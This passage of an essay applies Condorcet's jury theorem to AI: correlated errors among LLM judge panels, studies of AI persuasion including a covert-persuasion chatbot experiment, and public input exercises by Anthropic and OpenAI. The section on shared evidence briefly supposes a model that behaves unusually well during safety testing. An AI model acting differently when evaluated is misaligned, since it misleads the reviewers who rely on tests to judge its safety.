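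This is a serious problem for moral questions, though not for factual ones, since a regulator can check a forecast against what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a partial reply. The standard could be one that a society has already constructed, rather than a truth independent of all human opinion, as long as it existed before the vote. A panel might then judge whether a chatbot's answer respects a patient's right to information, as the law already defines it. Baum could still ask why the designers should accept that law.

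Some questions are ambiguous. In a presidential election, it may be unclear whether voters should say who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Asking people whether an AI answer is "good" has the same problem.

Voters can also judge their own interests, in which case the correct answer differs from person to person. Suppose a new rule would benefit 60 percent of people and harm the rest, and everyone has a 70 percent chance of judging correctly which group they are in. The expected vote for the rule is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54 percent, so a large electorate will almost certainly approve it. This result depends on knowledge being spread fairly evenly between the two groups. If those who would benefit are right 55 percent of the time and those who would lose are right 90 percent of the time, the expected vote for the rule is only 37 percent.

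### Knowledge and shared evidence

Doing better than a coin toss is harder on some questions than on others. A panel of climate scientists may easily see that temperatures will rise. If the question is whether they will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees, most members will probably answer no even if the correct answer is yes.

Larger groups can also do worse when some people know more than others. If one reviewer is right 80 percent of the time and two colleagues are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of the three is right only 74 percent of the time. It would take 17 independent people at 60 percent to match the first reviewer. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. With AI, a further difficulty is that the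 people who know a system best often work for the company that wants to release it.

Independence is the hardest assumption to meet. A secret ballot stops one person's vote from influencing another's, but voters still share evidence, training and ways of thinking. Suppose every member of a panel reads the same test report before deciding whether a model is safe. In nine cases out of ten, the report is sound and each member has a 70 percent chance of being right. In the tenth case, the report is misleading, perhaps because the model behaved unusually well during the test, and each member has only a 30 percent chance of being right.

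Each member is then right 66 percent of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a panel of 101 would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. In fact it is right about 90 percent of the time, because it is almost always right when the report is sound but almost always wrong when it isn't, and adding members doesn't correct for a bad report.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the jury theorem for voters who share evidence. Larger groups still do better as long as evidence that helps voters by a given amount is at least as common as evidence that misleads them by the same amount. But the group's reliability levels off at the share of cases in which the evidence points the right way, plus half of any cases in which it points neither way. When members pool what they know in discussion, each usually judges better, but they also become more likely to make the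 same mistake because they share more evidence.

### Whether honest voting is rational

People who want different outcomes can have reasons to vote dishonestly. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that voters can have such reasons even when they all want the group to be right.

Suppose three reviewers each run their own test on a model that is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each test flags 90 percent of dangerous models but also 40 percent of safe ones. One reviewer's test flags the model, so on her evidence it is 69 percent likely to be dangerous. Under majority rule, her vote changes the result only if her two colleagues disagree. If they vote honestly, that means one of their tests flagged the model and the other cleared it.

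Given two flags and one clear result, the model is only 46 percent likely to be dangerous, because a clear result is much stronger evidence than a flag. So she should vote "safe", even though she thinks the model is probably dangerous. On a panel of nine, an even split among her eight colleagues would lower the probability of danger to about 4 percent.

If all three reviewers reasoned this way, they would vote "safe" whatever their tests showed, and their votes would contain no information. The reasoning would then fail, because it assumes that the others vote honestly.

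The panel can solve the problem by declaring a model dangerous only if all three reviewers vote that way. A reviewer's vote then matters only if both colleagues' tests flagged the model. In that case, the model is 92 percent likely to be dangerous if her own test also flagged it, and 46 percent likely if it didn't. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, she does best by voting honestly.

The problem is probably minor in a large electorate, because one vote so rarely decides the result that even a slight preference for voting honestly outweighs the possible gain from this kind of calculation. It is more likely to arise on a small expert panel, where members know how reliable the tests are.

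### Condorcet's background conditions

Condorcet didn't think that people already met his theorem's assumptions, which is why he wanted institutions to promote them. Prasad links each condition to particular institutions:

| Condition | Institutions that would promote it |
|---|---|
| Honesty | a general right not to be deceived; contract law |
| Knowledge | a free press; free schooling for everyone |
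| Independence | voting by mail instead of in mass meetings |
| Numbers | votes for all, regardless of race or sex |
| Altruism | the promotion of ethical principles |

Condorcet allowed deception only when it was likely to reduce deception and error in the long run. He favored voting by mail because he expected people at mass meetings to form parties and stop thinking for themselves. That made sense when it was hard to coordinate over long distances, but today people who vote by mail may all have read the same posts or asked the same chatbot.

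Altruism is meant to keep a group from misusing its knowledge. The theorem doesn't require it, because selfish voters can also be right about the facts.

Condorcet hoped that better collective judgments would improve education and health, which would produce better-informed voters, who would then judge better still. The economist Thomas Malthus objected that resources limit population. Prasad replies with a model in which the number of voters is fixed. Their accuracy increases by some proportion after the majority judges correctly and decreases after it judges wrongly. He concludes that if their accuracy starts above 50 percent, its expected value approaches 100 percent, as long as each change stays within certain limits.

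That conclusion is too strong, because his limits allow the gains to shrink toward zero. If voters started at 60 percent, first gained 1 percentage point, and then made gains that were each half the size of the one before, they would never reach 62 percent. The model also assumes that groups learn from being right, though on many political questions nobody finds out who was right.

Prasad illustrates what happens without these conditions with a class of three-year-olds who have to decide when to cross a road. They know little about traffic and adopt whatever opinion a four-year-old bully holds. A majority vote would just repeat the bully's view, so the teacher should decide. If the aim is for the children to decide for themselves one day, the school has to teach them about roads and weaken the bully's influence, which may take years. A group can therefore choose a rule that suits its present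 conditions, or change those conditions so that the rule it wants would work.

Even an opinion leader with weak influence over voters can make a majority much less reliable. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyzes a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise uses her own judgment. If the leader is as reliable as everyone else, the correlation between any two votes is π².

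Suppose each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise judges for herself, correctly 60 percent of the time. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if she doesn't copy him and judges correctly, which has probability 0.6 × (1 − π). That falls below 1/2 once π exceeds 1/6. Beyond that point, a very large group is wrong whenever the leader is wrong, so it is no more reliable than he is. At π = 1/6 the correlation between votes is only 1/36, or about 0.03, which could easily go unnoticed in a small sample of votes.

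### Counting effective votes

One way to measure the cost of correlation is to ask how many independent votes would be as informative as the actual ones. If *k* votes each have variance *v* and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average is (*v*/*k*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]. The average of *m* independent votes has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

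*m* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ].

When votes are uncorrelated, *m* equals *k*. With a correlation of 0.5, nine votes are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes, and adding more can never raise that above 2, because *m* cannot exceed 1/φ.

This matters for AI because developers increasingly use panels of language models to judge other models' answers. They hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common choice among 100 people.

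The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. Nine models of the same accuracy with independent errors would have reached about 94 percent as a panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

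Obvious remedies didn't work. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Using one model per developer didn't help either, and the most similar pair came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. More sophisticated ways to combine votes generally recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy, even when Kohli used the correct answers to weight the judges.

Part of the correlation may come from the answer key, which treats the most common human answer as correct. People often disagree about these sentence pairs, and where the most common answer is debatable, several models could make the same "error" for good reasons. But this can't explain all of the correlation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed. It was worth 2.0 on a separate test in which the models chose the better of two AI answers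 and the right choice was clear. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have been worth between 4 and 6 votes on the sentence tasks. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may differ.

For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models accepted or rejected factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority barely helped, because the model usually repeated its mistakes.

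Li and Hai describe each judgment as a score with a shared part and an individual part, and measure the correlation between two models' scores. For freely downloadable models from different developers, it was about 0.6. Kohli's figure is on a different scale because it compares right and wrong answers. If each answer were right half the time, a score correlation of 0.6 would correspond to an error correlation of about 0.41, which is close to Kohli's figure.

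In a very large panel, the individual parts cancel out and the majority is wrong whenever the shared part is bad enough. If each member is right with probability *p* and the scores have correlation ρ, the chance of this is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the panel is wrong about 14 percent of the time however many members it has. A single member is wrong 20 percent of the time.

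Majority rule may also be wrong for a panel that screens for danger. If approving a bad program does more harm than rejecting a good one, the panel should require more approvals. In Li and Hai's tests, choosing the threshold based on the harm from each kind of error reduced expected losses by about 13 percent compared with majority rule, even on the false assumption that errors were independent. Allowing for correlation raised the reduction to about 16 percent. If models' errors are more alike on bad programs than on good ones, unanimous approval can be a warning that they have all missed a hidden flaw.

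### Disagreement on a good panel

Disagreement among AI systems does not necessarily mean that something has gone wrong, though people who consult several of them may take it that way. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time. Yet at least two advisers take each side in about 61 percent of cases.

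If advisers are independent and equally reliable, the margin shows how much to trust the majority. Each pair of opposing votes cancels out, so an 8–6 vote is as informative as a 2–0 vote. If each adviser is right 70 percent of the time and there is no prior reason to favor either answer, the majority is about 84 percent likely to be right in either case.

Agreement among judges is weaker evidence that they are right when their errors are correlated. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas judges with independent errors would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. If the members of a panel almost never disagree on hard questions, they are probably less diverse than they look.

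### AI advice and persuasion

AI systems can also affect how well people judge. Suppose 101 people, each right 60 percent of the time, consult the same assistant, which is right 90 percent of the time. Each follows it with probability 1/2 and otherwise decides alone. Each person's accuracy rises from 60 to 75 percent, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98 to 90 percent, because the majority is now almost always wrong when the assistant is. The same advice would raise the accuracy of a three-person majority from 65 to 83 percent, because three independent judgments are much less reliable together than 101.

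People might also follow an assistant because it is persuasive rather than reliable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. The debaters helped choose the policy issues, got paid time to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, AI raised charitable donations by 21 pence out of a possible £1, while canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

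AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied. This kind of persuasion can make people feel better informed while making them less likely to be right. It can also make them more likely to be right, because some of the AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders.

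The average shift from talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a campaign that reached people in the last week before a vote would need the effect to last only until the vote.

These experiments measure what happens once someone has agreed to a persuasive conversation, which may be rare in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this only when the subject fitted the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary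 version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A more sensitive scale combining three questions did show a slight effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points, though the researchers measured this immediately afterward.

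The main obstacle to covert persuasion was a lack of opportunity. After five weeks, the subject had come up for only a third of the participants in the covert group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, but by the end 40 percent had still never seen the subject mentioned. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

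That is reassuring about subjects people rarely discuss with a chatbot, but less so when voters ask one for help with a ballot question, because they then raise the subject themselves. A small effect can also matter in a large electorate if it pushes everyone the same way. If 100,001 independent voters are each right 50.5 percent of the time, the majority is right about 99.9 percent of the time. If a shared influence lowers each voter's chance of being right by one percentage point, to 49.5 percent, the majority is wrong about 99.9 percent of the time.

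## Public decisions about AI that have been tried

Since 2023, AI companies have asked thousands of people how AI systems should behave, and American towns have voted on whether to allow the data centers that run them. The companies kept the final decision, while most of the local votes were legally binding.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population on age, gender, income and region, though not on race, which its tools didn't cover. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or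 discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter excluded people whom the technology could still affect.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by the constitution Anthropic already used. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements. A typical participant voted on about one in seven of these.

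One statement they removed as irrelevant was that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no way to do. A model that can use the web could do this, so the statement would now describe a real and controversial option.

To choose among the statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose one group contains 80 percent of the participants:

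| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| Statement 2 | 95% | 50% | 86% | 0.48 |

The cut-off was 0.723, so only statement 1 would qualify. This protects a small group from principles it dislikes but, unlike proportional approval voting, doesn't give the group any of its own. The result also depends on how the software divides people into groups, since each group has the same weight whatever its size.

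Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, because they thought this made training more likely to work. The cut-off was not based on how much support a principle ought to need. They then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction to the model. They acknowledge that these steps left room for their own judgment.

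Participants mostly agreed with one another. For the median statement, the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing was 75 percentage points. But people can easily agree that a chatbot should be honest and respectful. Harder disagreements arise when principles conflict, and participants were not asked to resolve such conflicts or to vote on the list as a whole.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's constitution and the other used the company's. The two documents shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Raters found them about equally helpful and judged the company's version slightly more harmless, by a barely significant margin equivalent to winning 53 percent of comparisons.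 The public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

The researchers compared the models' answers to political survey questions with those of Americans. The public version was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, which they think is because it declined to give an opinion more often. A model can therefore follow the principles people choose without reflecting their opinions, and people who ask for impartiality may want this.

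The lower bias is weak evidence that public input improves models. Huang and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution and had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. The public's principles also differed in style, with more of them encouraging good behavior instead of forbidding bad behavior.

The experiment didn't commit Anthropic to anything. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude. According to *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), a small internal team wrote it with help from the model and some outside experts, but without public input. Landemore adds that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. That group was far larger than the 1,002 Americans, but the interviewer asked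 them how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, rather than having them decide on rules.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each person was given 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained the rankings. They didn't read or vote on the Model Spec itself.

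OpenAI also had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by how well they fitted the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed with it most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50 percent. The document also leaves room for interpretation, and earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the model's reading of it, as OpenAI points out. The model could therefore have matched people's rankings for reasons unrelated to the text.

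OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the rankings into proposed amendments. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read people's responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that people wanted the assistant to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this.

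OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected others as wrong in principle or impractical. They were less likely to adopt a change if it affected a more basic rule. They also considered dangers that the survey hadn't covered, such as mass political persuasion. That is sensible, because someone ranking four answers to one prompt can't see what would happen if a model gave such answers to millions of people. But OpenAI didn't take these considerations back to the participants or ask them whether the final proposals reflected their views.

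OpenAI mostly avoided the problem that social choice theory addresses, because its survey concentrated on preferences that were shared across the group. When people agree, almost any voting rule gives the same result. OpenAI left open what to do when people disagree, though it acknowledged that no single default would then satisfy everyone.

OpenAI has since written, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that it is investing in public feedback mechanisms like this one. In 2023, Landemore advised an OpenAI program that funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public input. She writes that the program fell far short of what the company's reach would allow.

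People responded individually both on Polis and in OpenAI's survey, which kept their answers fairly independent but gave them little chance to learn from one another. Meta has tried small-group discussion instead. In 2022, according to Landemore, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality. In two later forums, each with more than 1,000 participants, people discussed how chatbots should behave.

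### AI agents that speak for people

Few people have time to take part in every decision about AI, and some decisions depend on information that companies or governments keep secret. An AI agent could take part on a person's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this idea with 746 Americans, who divided imaginary budgets among AI safety priorities. A privacy budget, for example, covered consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, reduced data collection, and personal ownership of data.

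Each participant tried three processes in random order:

- Taking part: the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people.
- Agent: an AI agent interviewed the participant, then spoke for them in a discussion of the same kind.
- Single AI: one AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using that interview and four simulated ones.

Most people preferred to take part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average rating was 7.6 for taking part, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part, but that figure comes from only one of their measures.

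| Measure | Agent's lead over single AI (standard deviations) | Taking part's lead over single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of the three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

People therefore saw the agents as nearly as fair as taking part themselves, but less satisfying. However, taking part meant talking to AI agents, and some participants struggled to keep up with them. When the researchers asked people to compare the agent with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly.

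An agent also can't change its mind as the person might have, because it can argue only for what the person thought at the time of the interview. Participants' own preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part and 13.9 when an agent did so for them, a small difference.

In a separate experiment with 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues measured how close the group's final budget came to the one each person wanted. Agents had more influence if they spoke later in each round, or if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferred figures. Instructions to argue logically or use personal stories made no difference.

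Exaggerated figures worked better than no figures but less well than honest ones. That is encouraging, because members can gain by exaggerating when a group simply averages their numbers. But people could still gain by making their agents long-winded and stubborn. If everyone did this the advantage might cancel out, but at first only people who knew about it would benefit. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those on four rival models, and those on Mistral Large had less. If people had to supply their own agents, some might be able to buy more influence. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but haven't tested this.

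Another AI drafted each budget and revised it as the discussion went on, and no vote decided the result. That AI therefore had some of the power of a chair who controls what a committee votes on. In the experiment with people, all the agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they might make the same mistakes on factual questions even if the people they represented were very different.

The researchers first asked agents to write policies in ordinary language, but the agents agreed as soon as the rules allowed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another. Asking the public to approve a general statement about AI will probably lead to the same problem.

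### A citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI

Citizens' assemblies study and discuss an issue before making recommendations. Plans for assemblies on AI are further along than the assemblies themselves. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a global assembly that was then being set up, with climate as its first topic. In 2026 a campaign called Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for including citizens in international talks and began designing a toolkit for local assemblies.

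The most ambitious proposal comes from Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI, and his counterpart at OpenAI, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that such agreement won't stop the race, because each company and country fears that the others will keep going. They propose an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

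They treat the race as a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating, but only if everyone else cooperates too. Suppose each of five developers values a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while anyone else races at 0. A developer should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 75 percent chance that all four others will. If it thinks each of the others is independently 90 percent likely to slow down, the chance that all four will is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, so it races. At 95 percent each, the chance is about 81 percent, so it slows down.

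A small increase in trust can therefore end the race without a world authority to force the developers to stop. Landemore and Tang think this requires a way to check what each developer is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who work for the companies and use the companies' own definitions of danger would not reassure a rival government.

Trust wouldn't help if a developer preferred racing alone to a shared slowdown. If it valued racing alone at 5, it would race even if it were certain the others would stop. Some important players seem to have this preference. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly might persuade people that winning is less valuable or more dangerous than they think, but that is harder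 than assuring them that others will keep a promise.

The assembly's legitimacy is also open to question. A sample of 1,000 people drawn evenly from the world's population would include about 40 Americans and 170 Chinese. It would represent humanity well, but the US and Chinese governments, which have the most power over the pace of AI, might not accept its authority. Landemore answers a similar objection, that an online consultation would miss many people, by pointing out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. But governments backed those constitutions from the start, and a decision about the pace of AI may be hard to correct later.

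Another worry is that ordinary people lack the expertise. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept and to judging afterward whether institutions behaved properly, but not to diagnosing a technical failure. Diagnosis takes speed and specialist knowledge, and may involve information that is dangerous to share. Setting the pace of AI involves both kinds of task. An assembly could decide what risk of a catastrophe is tolerable, but experts would have to estimate the risk of training a particular model, and the pace would depend heavily on their estimates.

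Assemblies are still needed alongside opinion polls because a group that meets for several days can consider questions the polls don't answer. Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls worded the question differently, which may account for some of the range. None of these percentages shows how much slower people want AI to go, or whether they would still want a slowdown if China refused to join.

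If an assembly is too slow, Landemore suggests starting with chatbots, which could consult hundreds of millions of users and produce a draft set of principles within months. People would then test the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies followed by a global one could amend or replace it. The danger is that the AI systems would distort what people told them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that some of the models were more secular or individualist than any of those societies.

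### Local votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | all approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | all approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | all approved |
| Other limits, such as zoning rules or a public vote on large projects | 5 | all approved |
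| Review requirement for certain developments | 1 | defeated |
| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | all defeated |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | defeated |
| Advisory statement against data centers | 2 | both approved |
| Advisory statement in favor of data centers | 7 | all defeated |

Each measure offered only two options, so no majority cycle was possible, and majority rule met all of May's conditions. The wording doesn't seem to have decided the results, since voters approved 27 of the 28 measures on which "yes" meant limiting or opposing data centers and defeated all 13 on which "yes" meant the opposite.

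But someone had to choose which two options to offer. Suppose a town can allow data centers freely, allow them with conditions, or ban them:

| Share of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40% | ban, conditions, free |
| 35% | free, conditions, ban |
| 25% | conditions, ban, free |

Conditions would beat a ban by 60 percent to 40 and free development by 65 to 35. If the ballot offered only a ban or free development, the ban would win with 65 percent. That majority would be real, but it wouldn't show that a ban was most people's first choice. Perry, Ohio, offers an example of a middle option. It now requires financial guarantees from developers of very large data centers who seek certain tax breaks.

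Either citizens or a governing body can put a measure on the ballot, and *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker by the firm Redbud Consulting, records which of them did so in each case. AI may change who can put one there. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) writes that political groups already use AI to draft initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters.

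The choice of electorate also mattered. Residents were voting on issues that affected them directly. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organizers had opposed for years. But a data center can also affect electricity prices and water supplies outside the town, and the people who use its AI systems may live anywhere. If one town refuses, the developer may build in the next, whose residents had no vote in the first decision.

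These 41 places aren't representative of the country, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where people already object to a project. The results are still much stronger evidence of local opposition than a poll, since most of the voters knew their decision would take effect.

### Binding a company or a government

Nine of the 41 measures were advisory. The other 32 had legal consequences, though their reach was narrow. A ban controls how local land is used, but not whether the same model is trained elsewhere or how it behaves.

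Company exercises have the opposite problem. They directly concern how models behave, but the company is free to ignore the answers. In OpenAI's process, internal reviewers had a veto, so the same public rankings could have produced different amendments if the reviewers had thought differently. This makes it hard to tell how much influence the public had. If a company adopts only the proposals it already likes, a consultation can look successful without having changed anything. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging claims of public influence. Bachmann and colleagues explain that the scale runs from minimal consultation to substantive collective control.

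One way to bind a company is to give the public a place in its governance. Democracy Without Borders reports that Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested replacing OpenAI's appointed board with a citizens' assembly drawn from around the world, or adding the assembly alongside the board. That could give an assembly real power over one developer but not over its rivals, so it wouldn't determine how fast the whole industry moves.

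Rules for the AI industry currently depend on voluntary promises. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes an accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026, and a standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and funding themselves. The companies modeled their standards body on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Austin objects that the brokers' body works because a government regulator supervises it, and the AI companies' body has no such supervisor.

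Landemore expects a global constitution for AI to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but gained influence over decades. Countries that refused to join could lose access to joint research or chip supplies. Such a constitution might work for broad principles about what AI is for, but it is much less suitable for setting the pace of AI, because a limit that took decades to gain authority would come too late.

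Binding public decisions aren't always desirable. A company would have been unwise to commit in advance to whatever 1,002 people approved after voting on a few dozen statements each, with no discussion and little information. It could still promise to publish every proposal that reached a stated level of support, adopt it or explain why not by a fixed date, and let participants respond. For emergencies, *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* suggests that an assembly set limits beforehand on what officials may do, so that they can act quickly without defining their own powers.
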